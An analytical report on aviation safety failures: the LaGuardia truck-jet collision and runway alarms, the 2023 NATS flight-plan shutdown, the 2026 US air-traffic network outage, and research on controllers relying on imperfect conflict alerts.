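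The lights are designed to go out two or three seconds before an aircraft reaches the crossing, presumably so that waiting traffic can move off promptly behind it. A vehicle standing at the line needs longer than that to reach the runway. The lights had been red for almost all of Truck 1's approach. When they went out, the truck was already moving at about 30 mph and could no longer have stopped short, so the change probably made no difference.

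John Cox, a former airline pilot, told Newsday (2026) that the truck should not have entered the runway while the lights were on, even with a clearance. As at Überlingen, a person and an automatic system gave contradictory instructions, and the crew followed the person. But the crew may not have seen the lights. Jeff Guzzetti, an aviation safety expert, pointed out that it was dark and the pavement was wet. The preliminary report's summary of the crew interviews does not mention the lights.

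According to the summary, the firefighter who operated the truck's water turret remembered hearing "stop stop stop" on the tower frequency, but did not know whom it was for. When he heard "Truck 1", he realised that the order was for his crew, and then noticed that they were already on the runway. The controller had just given another aircraft a taxiing instruction, so the first words could have sounded like part of that instruction. The truck carried a tablet that showed nearby traffic and could warn the crew that they were approaching a runway, but it could not predict a collision.

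### What an alarm could have changed

An alarm in the tower does not stop a truck. The controller has to take it in and make a call, the crew has to understand it, and the driver has to brake. At Kennedy, the first step took five seconds. Assume that the crew then needs two seconds to recognise that a call is for them, that the driver needs two more to react, and that the truck loses 9 mph each second under braking. The outcome then depends heavily on when the alarm sounds:

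| Alarm sounds | Controller calls | Crew understands | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:37:07, as the truck sets off | 23:37:12 | 23:37:14 | stops about 200 feet short of the runway |
| 23:37:11 | 23:37:16 | 23:37:18 | stops just short |
| 23:37:13 | 23:37:18 | 23:37:20 | stops on the runway |
| 23:37:17, near the holding line | 23:37:22 | 23:37:24 | collision |

The controller noticed the danger without an alarm and made his first call at about 23:37:15. If he took five seconds to react to an alarm, it would have had to sound before 23:37:10 to prompt an earlier call. At that point, the truck had been moving for less than three seconds.

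An alarm based on movement probably would not have sounded so early. At 23:37:11 the truck was travelling at 12 mph and would have taken 24 seconds to reach the runway at that speed. The jet was about 12 seconds from the crossing, so a program that assumed constant speeds would have predicted that the jet would pass well ahead of the truck. By 23:37:17 the truck had accelerated, and both were six or seven seconds away. A more cautious rule could trigger an alarm for any vehicle moving towards a runway in use, but that would include vehicles only driving up to the line to wait. The NTSB has not said when ASDE-X would have sounded if it had tracked the truck, or whether an alarm would have prevented the collision. Rick Castaldo, a retired FAA engineer who helped install earlier versions of the system, said it was hard to say whether a transponder would have prevented it, according to CBS News'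 *Deadly LaGuardia Airport crash investigation prompts Port Authority to install transponders*.

On the assumptions above, a driver who understood the first call at once could have stopped the truck in about 110 feet, or about 160 feet with brakes half as strong, and 300 feet remained. Cox doubted that the truck could have stopped even if the driver had braked at the first call, given its weight and its speed of 29 mph, but it reached that speed only at around the second call. If the estimate is right, the seconds lost to uncertainty about who should stop mattered more than the truck's weight, and a call that began with "Truck 1" might have helped as much as an alarm.

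An early alarm would also have let the controller tell the pilots to abandon their landing. The pilots had another possible warning, because their cockpit recorder picked up the request from the truck and the clearance for it to cross.

### One controller, two frequencies

Two controllers were in the tower, each with nearly 20 years of experience. One normally handled the runways, and the other normally handled the taxiways and was in charge of the shift. While the controller in charge coordinated the response to the United emergency, the runway controller took over the radio calls on both frequencies. He therefore had to remember the approaching jet while directing aircraft and emergency vehicles on the ground.

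Delays had pushed traffic after 10 p.m. that night to more than double what was scheduled, according to data from the analytics firm Cirium cited in Funk (2026), *NTSB says firefighter heard 'stop, stop' before LaGuardia collision*. A dozen flights landed between 11 p.m. and the crash. Two controllers was the standard number for the midnight shift, but the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the agency's air traffic specialists had been concerned about such shifts "for years", according to Jalopnik's *LaGuardia's Runway Warning System Didn't Activate Before Fatal Crash*.

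In August the FAA found that two controllers had gone home an hour early that night (ABC7's *2 air traffic controllers left early* (2026)). Sources quoted in ABC News' *FAA looking to fire LaGuardia air traffic controllers after deadly March collision* (2026) said the agency wanted to dismiss them. If they were still supposed to be on duty at 23:37, one of them could have taken over the taxiway frequency. That would have addressed the cause of the mistake, whereas an alarm could only have limited its consequences.

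### Transponders, before and after

In May 2025, ten months before the crash, the FAA recommended, but did not require, that airports fit transponders to their emergency vehicles. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which runs LaGuardia, began a trial at Newark in December 2025. On the day of the NTSB's preliminary report, the Port Authority's executive director said it had made no equipment changes since the crash (The Spokesman-Review's *Communication failures played role in deadly crash at LaGuardia, NTSB says*). Five days later, it announced it would equip fire trucks and other airfield vehicles at LaGuardia, Kennedy and Newark with transponders.

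Many airports were ahead of LaGuardia in putting transponders on ground vehicles. CBS News surveyed the 35 airports with ASDE-X for *LaGuardia runway crash highlights importance of transponders on airport vehicles*, and 26 said they used them on at least some vehicles. Denver has had them for 13 years. Denver, Boston and Milwaukee require a vehicle without one to get permission before going near a runway, so that staff can watch it closely.

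Castaldo blamed cost for the gaps elsewhere. In May 2026 the FAA (2026) set aside $16.5 million to equip about 1,900 of its own vehicles with transponders, or roughly $8,700 each. At that rate, equipping all seven vehicles in the LaGuardia convoy would have cost about $61,000. The FAA had not fully equipped its own fleet when it advised the airports, and it said the crash led it to speed up a project it was already planning.

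If the seven vehicles had carried transponders, ASDE-X could have distinguished them even when their radar reflections merged. An AVweb reader who claimed to be a retired controller objected that the convoy's labels would overlap on the screen. That could make the display harder to read, but the alarm software could still track each vehicle separately.

### Cameras in the tower

Some specialists want towers to have a detector that doesn't rely on equipment in the vehicles. Hong Kong's airport uses a system from Searidge Technologies that applies a neural network to camera images and combines them with radar, satellite data and flight plans. *LaGuardia Crash Bolsters Case for Using AI in Air Control Towers* (Whitley, Lee and Philip, 2026) describes a simulation in which the system labels a barely visible vehicle at the edge of a runway and warns the controller before a landing jet reaches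 it. Michael McCormick, a former FAA official now at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, said such a system "could have helped" at LaGuardia because it can track a vehicle without a transponder.

Cameras offer a useful independent check on radar, since trucks that merge on radar may still look separate in an image. But a staged scene in a simulator provides little evidence of how often the system misses vehicles or raises false alarms on a wet night, and the article doesn't give those rates. Cameras could also have trouble telling vehicles apart in a tight group, especially from a low angle. An ICAO working paper quoted in the article warns that people can rely too much on advanced automation and pay less attention in emergencies.

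More information about the truck might not have prevented the controller's mistake, since he had spoken to its crew and knew which taxiway they wanted to cross from. He needed a reminder of the jet before he gave the clearance. A camera system that reacted only once the truck moved would have had just a few seconds to warn him, as ASDE-X did. A monitor that also tracked the controller's clearances could have warned him as soon as he cleared the truck, 20 seconds before the collision.

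Another approach is to warn pilots directly. According to the NTSB's *Air Traffic Control Issues, Lack of Safety Technology Led to Near-Collision*, the agency recommended after the Kennedy incident that the FAA work with manufacturers on a system to alert flight crews to traffic on a runway. A direct alert would save the time a controller takes to react and radio the crew. The system would still have to track the truck reliably, and pilots seconds from touchdown would have to decide immediately whether to climb away.

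## Two national stoppages: Britain in 2023 and the United States in 2026

On 28 August 2023, the program that prepares flight plans for Britain's controllers shut down, and airlines spent days dealing with cancelled and delayed flights. On 13 November 2026, a flood of messages disrupted the network that carries radar and radio signals to American control centres, and the FAA halted departures across the country for nearly five hours. Aircraft already in the air landed safely both times. Both stoppages were common-cause failures, because one fault affected the main equipment and its backup.

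### One flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris

NATS, which runs air traffic control in British airspace, receives flight plans through EUROCONTROL. A plan gives the route as a list of waypoints, which are named positions. EUROCONTROL converts the airline's plan to a European format, adds waypoints and sends the result to the countries that need it. In Britain, a program called FPRSA-R picks out the part of the route in UK airspace and passes it to an older system, which presents it to controllers. According to NATS, FPRSA-R had processed more than 15 million plans since September 2018 without causing a delay.

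At 08:32 on 28 August, a public holiday, the program received a correctly filed plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel of outside experts wrote for the British regulator, describes how the program searched for the points where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace. The program accepted an exit point only if the same name appeared in the airline's original plan.

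| Search | Waypoint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to UK airspace | APSOV | accepted |
| Exit, first candidate | SITET | rejected, because EUROCONTROL had added it |
| Exit, second candidate | ETRAT | rejected for the same reason |
| Exit, third candidate | DVL, for Deauville in France | accepted, because the airline's plan also contained a DVL |

The DVL in the airline's plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The program therefore had a route on which the aircraft left British airspace long before entering it. The route failed a plausibility check, and the program disconnected itself and went into maintenance mode, a fail-safe state that keeps wrong data away from controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same search and stopped too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

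More than 3,000 waypoints share a name with another one, so duplicates alone do not stop the program. This flight's route had one DVL before British airspace and another just after it. The airline's plan listed only the first and also left out the real exit point. If any one of these conditions had been absent, the program would have processed the plan. The same flight had operated many times, but its exact track changes from day to day.

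NATS had foreseen duplicate names and specified that the software must cope with them. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, left out the necessary logic when it wrote the code, which had proved more complex than expected. NATS argues that the formal tests did not include the combination of attributes, six by its count, because nobody could have predicted it. The panel, however, expected the manufacturer to test every requirement in the specification and NATS to check the result. It told NATS to review how it assures its software.

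Six attributes that can each be present or absent give only 64 combinations, which the program could process in about five minutes at its normal rate, but a tester would have to know which six to vary. A tester who started from the written requirement would at least have known to put the same name on both sides of British airspace. One such plan might still have passed, so the tester would have needed to try many variations.

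### What an identical backup adds

The two FPRSA-R channels were in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware.

Suppose each of two channels fails once in 10,000 demands, where a demand is any occasion on which it has to work. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million. Now suppose that 5 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that stops both. Engineers often call this share β. If *p* is the chance that one channel fails, then approximately

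chance that both fail = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

The first term is 0.05 × 1/10,000, or one in 200,000. The second is about one in 110 million, so it adds almost nothing. The pair now fails 500 times as often as it would if the channels were independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both fail once in | Both fail once in, if each channel is ten times more reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 million | 10 billion |
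| 1% | 1 million | 10 million |
| 5% | 200,000 | 2 million |
| 100% | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Making each channel ten times more reliable would make the pair a hundred times safer if their failures were independent, but only ten times safer if even 1 percent of failures had a shared cause. A third identical channel would add almost nothing, because the shared cause would stop all three.

The share also depends on the type of fault. It may be small for a broken power supply, but it was 100 percent for the missing logic because both channels ran the same code on the same plan. NATS and Frequentis Comsoft told the panel that the backup was mainly for hardware failures. The usual remedy for software faults is a second program written by a different team. NATS does this for radio and radar but says the cost is a major obstacle elsewhere, and neither company knew of any air traffic organisation that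 does it for flight plans. A second program written to the same specification would repeat any mistake in it, but here the specification was right and the code was wrong, so a second team might well have included the missing logic.

It would have been much cheaper to withhold from the backup any flight plan that had just stopped the main channel. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the system should have been designed to do this.

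### Four hours of stored data and six hours of repair

Controllers still had flight plans after the shutdown. The older system stores plans for the next four hours, so it had data until about 12:30. The data went out of date as aircraft changed speed, height or route, and staff now had to type in the changes. The control centre at Swanwick had seven terminals for this work, which together could handle about 60 plans an hour. The program handles 700 to 800 an hour in a busy period. Staff at the other centre, Prestwick, had terminals but no training in entering full plans.

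NATS told the panel that after about two hours, changes come in faster than staff can type them in, so storing more data would not delay restrictions for long. NATS therefore had to reduce traffic.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both channels stop |
| 10:43 | NATS formally contacts EUROCONTROL about restrictions |
| 11:00 | Limit of 360 flights an hour takes effect |
| 12:20 | Limit falls to 60 an hour |
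| 13:00 | Limit falls to 30 an hour |
| 14:32 | Automatic processing is fully restored |
| 15:24 | NATS begins to ease the limits |
| 18:03 | The last limits end |

The limits hold aircraft on the ground only at airports in Europe and neighbouring regions, so flights from farther away kept coming, as did aircraft already in the air. Staff prioritised updates for airborne flights, which kept the controllers' data accurate but left little capacity for new departures.

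Meanwhile, every attempt to reconnect FPRSA-R failed. A message switch in front of it holds a queue of plans and deletes each one only when FPRSA-R has finished processing it. FPRSA-R never finished processing the Paris plan, so the plan stayed at the front. Each time engineers reconnected the program, the switch sent the plan again and FPRSA-R shut down again. NATS had created a separate queue to hold back new plans, but the Paris plan was not in it. The program's log contained the time of the failure and a mass of data, but nothing that identified the plan.

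The engineers on site covered 50 to 60 systems each and could make only a first diagnosis. Because of the holiday, the specialist for FPRSA-R was on call at home. The specialist tried to fix the fault remotely, then took an hour and a half to reach Swanwick, because a full restart could not be done remotely. The team followed the usual order of escalation and did not turn to a design expert until more than three hours after the failure. The expert did not recognise the fault message. More than four hours after the failure, NATS called Frequentis Comsoft, whose engineers understood how the switch and the program interact. By the company's own estimate, its engineers worked out within 30 minutes that NATS had to move the Paris plan into the holding queue.

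Calling the manufacturer earlier would probably have made more difference than any extra equipment. NATS restored the service less than two hours after it made the call. If it had called at 09:30 and the recovery had taken just as long, the program would have been running again by 11:30, an hour before the stored data ran out. That estimate may be slightly optimistic, because NATS's engineers had ruled out several causes before the actual call.

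Keeping specialists on site at all hours would be far more expensive. NATS estimated it would take 102 extra staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The panel put the total cost of the failure at £75 million to £100 million, so this cover would have to prevent a similar failure every four to nine years to pay for itself. In August 2023 it would have saved a specialist's 90-minute journey to the site, but the restart that followed did not fix the fault. The panel suggested such cover only for the busy summer months.

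### Rejecting one plan instead of all of them

Stopping was defensible given the information available to the program. A route that ends before it begins may be an isolated anomaly, but it may also mean that the incoming data are corrupt or that the program is damaging every flight plan it processes. Controllers base decisions on these data. The review found no safety incidents that resulted directly from the failure.

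NATS and Frequentis Comsoft gave the panel three reasons why the program did not set the plan aside and carry on. The error stopped the program from completing the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue. The program could not determine whether one plan was affected or many. Messages about a flight must also stay in order, because later ones overwrite parts of earlier ones, and an update may go wrong if the original is missing. After long discussions with NATS, the panel still concluded that the design should have isolated the plan.

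The panel has the better case. A different design could have avoided the trouble with the queue. Setting aside every later message about the same flight would solve the ordering problem, and counting failures would greatly help to distinguish one bad plan from many. The program could isolate the first bad plan, sound an alarm and continue, but shut down if three plans failed within ten minutes. A single strange plan from Los Angeles would not trigger the shutdown. At 800 plans an hour, about 130 arrive in ten minutes. If a fault produced an impossible route in one plan out of ten, the third failure would typically come after little more than two minutes.

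This rule would let some damaged plans through before the third failure if they looked plausible. But plans normally enter the older system four hours before a controller needs them, which gives staff time to find and correct the suspect ones. Staff also need to deal with the isolated plan, or the aircraft could arrive without any data on the controller's screen. NATS already had people who retyped the few plans its software rejected. At the rate they worked that day, one of them would have spent about seven minutes on the Paris flight.

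### The cost, and what NATS changed

According to NATS, about three quarters of planned flights operated. The cancellations left crews and aircraft in the wrong places, and the last rerouted passengers did not complete their journeys until the following weekend. The Civil Aviation Authority estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 people. Airlines bore about £65 million of the total cost.

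Airlines complained most about how slowly NATS told them of the failure. NATS held its first conference call with them at 11:45, more than three hours after the failure, and several smaller airports and airlines learned of it from the media. NATS worried that early warnings about problems that were soon fixed would themselves cause disruption. This is the false-alarm problem again, but here the recipients said they wanted the warnings.

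NATS quickly installed filters in the message switch to block similar plans, corrected the program on the night of 18 September 2023, and replaced its conference-call system. Its own investigation recommended setting rules for when engineers must call a supplier and reviewing whether one person should be in charge of an incident. Among other things, the panel wanted earlier warnings, a policy on where NATS needs different software in its backups, and regular joint rehearsals with airlines and airports. As of May 2024, a rehearsal was planned for later that year, and NATS was considering better remote access and more support from suppliers. An inquiry into a 2014 NATS outage had already criticised the lack of joint planning, which is a good reason to repeat the rehearsals.

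The regulator had not audited any of the upgrades to FPRSA-R, partly because it judged, correctly, that a failure would not endanger aircraft. The panel recommended that, when choosing what to audit, the regulator also consider how much traffic a system's emergency mode can handle.

A replacement for both FPRSA-R and the older system is due in 2030, after being planned first for the 2000s and then for 2015. By 2030, the staff who know the old systems will have retired. NATS said it is "effectively impossible" to keep an up-to-date map of how its systems connect, and listed this as a minor finding. The panel called it a major finding. Engineers spent hours on a queue they did not fully understand, which supports the panel's view.

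### A router in Arkansas

The American failure began in the network that connects radars, radio stations and control centres. The contractor L3Harris runs it for the FAA and is replacing old copper lines with optical fibre. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November 2026, radar and radio signals became unreliable at the en route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude. The FAA halted departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air.

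Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy initially said that the fault affected all 22 centres and that overloaded switches and routers had given inconsistent data, according to The Watchers' *FAA grounds all departing flights across the US after communications outage* (2026). The FAA said only that "multiple" centres were affected. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that the agency later put the number at 17 of the 22, along with several facilities that handle aircraft approaching and leaving airports. Some radar and radio channels worked throughout. Officials found no sign of a cyberattack, and the maker of SMART, the new route-planning tool, denied any connection between the tool and the outage.

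FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress the most detailed account on 1 December, as reported in Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026). On 21 October an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install a new router at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. He came back on 13 November and again had trouble configuring it. He did not know that the main fibre line had a fault. When he forced the installation through, the router sent a flood of messages over a backup copper line, and they spread across the network.

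Duffy put the flood at more than 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to Bohrer and D'Innocenzio in *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights*. He later told senators that messages had circulated repeatedly. The FAA has not said whether the number of copies doubled with each pass, but if it did, ten passes would have turned one message into 1,024. The older routers, which control the flow of radar and radio signals, could not handle the load. Controllers at times had trouble on both their primary and backup lines, so the backups gave them little protection during the flood.

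Bedford's account comes from a preliminary analysis, and the companies involved dispute parts of the story.

| Claim | Who made it | Evidence by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Overloaded switches and routers gave inconsistent data | Duffy, on the day | agrees with later accounts |
| The problem was confined to Cisco routers made from 2001 to 2006 | unnamed government sources, speaking to CBS News | rests on those sources |
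| A fibre fault upset the new router, and the technician forced the installation through | Bedford | preliminary finding |
| The two types of router are incompatible | L3Harris | Duffy and Cisco say they can work together |
| The new router worked as the installer had configured it | Hewlett Packard Enterprise, its maker | Duffy also says the router was sound |

The CBS report summarised in *FAA Ground Stop 2026 Cause* (Iseminger, 2026) also said a preliminary investigation had traced the flood to the router replacement. That weekend Duffy was still asking whether L3Harris had made a mistake or installed a faulty device, but by December he was calling it the contractor's error. L3Harris said a recent change from copper to fibre on one circuit had made the incompatibility worse (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*).

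These explanations may differ less than they seem to, since two devices can work together when technicians configure them correctly and flood a network when they don't. The explanation matters for the remedy and probably for who pays. L3Harris has asked a router manufacturer to change its software, whereas an installation error would call for better procedures at L3Harris. Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Scripps News that everyone involved expects lawsuits and has little interest in explaining what happened.

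The outage could prove expensive. Duffy said it caused more than 18,000 cancellations and disrupted over 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026). Counts of first-day cancellations range from about 9,100 to 12,500, and some of those flights would have been cancelled anyway.

### Who noticed, and who could find the source

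Controllers noticed the unreliable signals, but finding their source took longer. An FAA employee helped trace the trouble to El Dorado hours after it began, according to *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The Journal also saw an analysis by Cisco, which concluded that L3Harris had prolonged the failure by detecting the instability late. Cisco made the routers that were overwhelmed, so it has an interest in blaming the contractor. Duffy said L3Harris had refused to hand over its logs. L3Harris said FAA officials had been reading them at its headquarters since the day after the failure.

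The FAA had good reason to stop departures before anyone knew the cause. An intermittent radar picture is in some ways worse than a blank screen, because a controller may not know which positions are current. A ground stop does not directly help aircraft already in the air, but it prevents new ones from adding to the controllers' work. The FAA could perhaps have kept flights moving between the five unaffected centres, but it did not yet know where the flood came from, so it could not know that the flood would not reach them.

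The quicker remedy was to isolate the source. L3Harris eventually blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, which was also sending too many messages. Technicians also disabled a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers. Isolating the source in this way resembles setting aside the Paris flight plan. An automatic limit could cut off any site that makes, say, 50 connection attempts a second when its normal rate is two. If the limit tripped by mistake, controllers would lose one radar or radio station, which neighbouring stations can often cover. The limit would have to run on equipment that the excess traffic could not overwhelm first.

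Duffy has suggested hiring a company such as AT&T or Verizon to help monitor the network, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. He has also asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and audit the FAA's supervision of it. An outside company would be a more independent monitor than L3Harris only if it took its own measurements, because if it relied on L3Harris's alarms, it would miss any fault that didn't trigger them.

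### Earlier American failures

In January 2023, the FAA halted domestic departures for less than two hours after its database of notices to pilots failed. These notices warn of hazards such as closed runways. The agency found that contract workers had accidentally deleted files, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). A backup that copies every change immediately doesn't protect against this, because it copies the deletion too. An older copy can restore the files if someone has checked that it works.

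The Hindustan Times reports that L3Harris was also at the centre of disruptions around Dallas in 2025, and around Minneapolis and Newark. Bedford mentioned a regional outage in the north-east in September 2026, presumably the one that began when a construction crew cut a fibre line in New Jersey. He said the network "breaks every day" somewhere, usually without delaying flights because other lines take over. These daily faults therefore often test how the backups handle single broken lines, but not how they handle a flood that travels along every line at once.

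The closest precedent is a router failure in November 2009, which disrupted flights without grounding them nationwide. Afterwards the FAA adopted procedures to make network changes safer. Bedford told Congress that he didn't think the procedures had been effective, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*.

### Testing the backup and the change

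The simplest test of a backup is to switch off the main system and see whether the backup takes over. FPRSA-R would have passed this test every time, and on 28 August the backup did take over at once. Tests have to include the kinds of fault that can reach both systems:

| Test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Switch off the main channel | whether the backup takes over after a hardware failure |
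| Send a plan that stops the main channel | whether the backup stops on the same plan |
| Restart with that plan still in the queue | whether engineers can identify and remove it |
| Flood a laboratory copy of the network | whether the backup lines stay usable |
| Overload a router on purpose | whether its alarm sounds, and who receives it |
| Telephone the supplier on a public holiday | how long it takes to reach someone who can help |

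Engineers can run the second and third tests without predicting the Paris flight. They can insert an artificial error that makes the program shut down on a marked plan, then watch what the backup and the queue do. This lets them test what happens after a fault, even if nobody could have foreseen how the fault would arise.

Officials pointed out that technicians had installed the same type of router at least 68 times without trouble, but that record does not rule out a substantial failure rate. If each installation had a 4 percent chance of causing a failure, 68 in a row would still go well about 6 percent of the time. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that the programme involves converting more than 3,600 routers, so a 4 percent failure rate would mean about 144 failures. The true rate is probably much lower, but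 68 successes are too few to show that. If all of them took place on healthy lines, they also provide no evidence about what happens on a damaged one. Testing the change in a laboratory with a deliberately faulty fibre would have been more informative than another routine success.

The failed attempt on 21 October was a warning. A rule requiring technicians to disconnect any router that rejects its configuration, and to have the line tested before trying again, might have exposed the fibre fault in the following three weeks. The technician would also not have had to decide alone, at a remote site, whether to continue. Before a new router carries live traffic, a second person could monitor the network load from the control centre, with authority to disconnect the router.

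Doing the work on a Friday afternoon also made the damage worse. National Highways did its disruptive software maintenance at night. But at quiet times the people who can repair a failed change are more likely to be at home, as NATS found on the bank holiday, so a contractor who works at night needs the specialist and the router manufacturer on call before starting. The FAA has suspended further installations while it investigates.

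## Experiments on controllers who watch an automatic conflict detector

An automatic conflict detector can fail by giving no warning, which is less obvious than a flight-plan program shutting down, and the controller then has to notice the danger without help. According to a book on air traffic control from the National Academies Press, some equipment failures and human errors are inevitable, but they will probably do little damage if someone or something catches and corrects them. To test whether controllers can catch and correct such errors, researchers have given them a conflict detector that makes mistakes.

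### Controllers with a reliable aid and an inaccurate one

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) ran two simulator experiments with experienced, fully qualified controllers, described in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*. The traffic followed a proposal called Free Flight, in which pilots choose their own heading, altitude and speed and are mainly responsible for staying apart. Controllers manage the flow and intervene only if two aircraft get too close. *Integrated Automation Enhances Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection Performance Under Free Flight* (Parasuraman and Metzger, 2005) reports that in earlier simulations, controllers struggled to find such conflicts in time without an aid. One likely reason is that they have not given the instructions themselves, so they don't know what each pilot intends.

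In the first experiment the aid worked reliably, and the controllers performed better with it and reported a lighter mental workload. In the second the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers were worse at detecting a particular conflict with it than without it, which made them a weaker backup when the aid failed.

The two results are compatible, because an aid can reduce the total number of overlooked conflicts while making its own misses harder to catch. If *h* is the share of conflicts the aid detects, *c* is the share of the remaining conflicts that the controller finds, and the controller deals with every alert, then

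share of conflicts overlooked = (1 − *h*)(1 − *c*).

Suppose a controller without an aid finds 900 of every 1,000 conflicts and overlooks 100. The next table shows how many conflicts go unnoticed with an aid, depending on how well the controller keeps searching:

| Share of the aid's misses that the controller finds | Overlooked per 1,000 if the aid detects 98% | Overlooked per 1,000 if the aid detects 80% |
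|---|---|---|
| 90%, as without an aid | 2 | 20 |
| 40% | 12 | 120 |
| None | 20 | 200 |

With the better aid, even a controller who stops searching misses only a fifth as many conflicts as before. With the worse aid, a controller whose own detection rate falls to 40 percent misses more conflicts than one with no aid. For that controller, an aid has to detect at least 83 percent of conflicts to be worth having.

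Experiments like these have to be small because qualified controllers are hard to spare from their shifts. Only eight took part in a later American simulation of conflict alerts. If two out of eight controllers overlook a failure, the true miss rate among controllers could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 65 percent.

Failures also have to occur far more often in a simulator than at work. If an aid misses one conflict in 1,000 and a controller meets ten conflicts a shift, 200 shifts a year, the controller will experience a miss about once every six months, while an experiment lasting a few hours must include at least one. People who have recently seen an aid fail probably watch it more closely, so simulators may make human monitoring look better than it is. They could also make it look worse, because a controller at work knows the sector well and has real aircraft to protect.

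### How accurate an aid has to be

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, looked for a minimum level of accuracy on behalf of the FAA. They pooled 34 comparisons from 12 experiments, in which people did a task with an imperfect aid and without one. The participants could always see the raw data and knew that the aid made mistakes. The analysis measured the benefit by Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The best-fitting line was

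*d* = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

where reliability is the share of all situations that the aid judges correctly, including those in which it rightly stays silent. The line crosses zero at 65 percent. Below that, people would on average do better without the aid.

This threshold is very uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 39 to 72 percent, and reliability explains only about a quarter of the variation between results. Only two of the 12 experiments found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group. Only one, by Rovira and Parasuraman in 2010, tested certified air traffic controllers. Its results differ sharply from those of an experiment by Dixon and others in 2007, in which students flew a simulated aircraft and the aid helped with a secondary task:

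| Participants | Dangers the aid detected | Alerts that were real | Effect on performance (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 67% | 100% | 0.07 |
| Controllers | 100% | 75% | 0.49 |
| Students | 20% | 100% | −1.01 and 0.37 |
| Students | 100% | 56% | −2.23 and −2.37 |

The controllers gained almost nothing from an aid that missed a third of the conflicts, even though all its alerts were correct. They gained moderately from one that found every conflict but was wrong in a quarter of its alerts. The students did far worse with frequent false alarms, but their aid sounded in 80 percent of harmless situations. A moderate number of false alarms may therefore be worth accepting in order to catch every conflict.

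The reliability figure for an aid already in use is open to argument, because it depends on which events are counted. The FAA's conflict probe uses flight plans to predict conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. Engineers tested it on recorded traffic from the Washington en route centre, after shifting flight times so that some aircraft came into conflict. The probe almost never missed a conflict completely, so they counted late warnings as misses. They also chose which harmless pairs of aircraft to count, including only those that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other.

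Whether to count the pairs of aircraft that the probe correctly leaves unflagged can greatly change its measured reliability. Suppose the probe detects 95 of 100 conflicts, raises 150 false alarms and correctly leaves the other 9,750 pairs unflagged. It has classified 98 percent of the 10,000 pairs correctly. If those 9,750 pairs are excluded, on the grounds that no controller would have worried about them, its reliability is 95 out of 250, or 38 percent. Rein and colleagues found the same problem with the real probe, which scored above the whole range of plausible thresholds when such pairs were counted and below it when they were excluded.

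### False alerts in real traffic

Records of conflict alert, the safety net that looks two to three minutes ahead, show how controllers behave at work. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined the radar tracks around 497 alerts at five American facilities. They assessed whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course or altitude, how long this took, and whether the aircraft lost separation.

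Forty-seven percent of the alerts were false. The researchers looked for but did not find a "cry-wolf" effect, in which people who hear too many false alarms ignore a real one or respond late. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to leave them unanswered, and losses of separation were no more common. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

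This evidence comes from working controllers, so the objections to simulators don't apply. But with only five facilities, a simple correlation between false-alert rate and response time would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a modest effect. All five facilities also had false alerts, so the study can't show how controllers would behave if there were none.

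Elsewhere the share of false alerts is much higher. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from 11 months in West African upper airspace, of which expert reviewers classed 313 as false. A controller who responds promptly when half of the alerts are real may not do so when only about one in 158 is, but two real alerts are too few to test this.

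Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of American en route conflict alerts were nuisance alerts. They based this on how long alerts lasted, how often controllers responded to them and when. The estimate is therefore a poor basis for judging whether controllers ignore real dangers, because an alert that a controller wrongly ignored could look like a nuisance.

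The cry-wolf effect does occur in other settings. Wickens and Colcombe (2007, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*) asked student pilots to do a tracking task similar to flying while watching for conflicts on a traffic display. As false alerts became more common, the students complied with alerts less often. Their tracking improved, presumably because they interrupted it less.

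### Why both findings can hold

Metzger and Parasuraman's second experiment used a simulator to test how well controllers find a conflict when their automated aid is inaccurate. Wickens and colleagues used radar records to study the opposite kind of error, an alarm that sounds too often. Their study started from 497 alerts, so it included no conflicts that the system missed and could not have found the problem that appeared in the simulator. Controllers can respond to every alert and still search too little for conflicts when no alert sounds.

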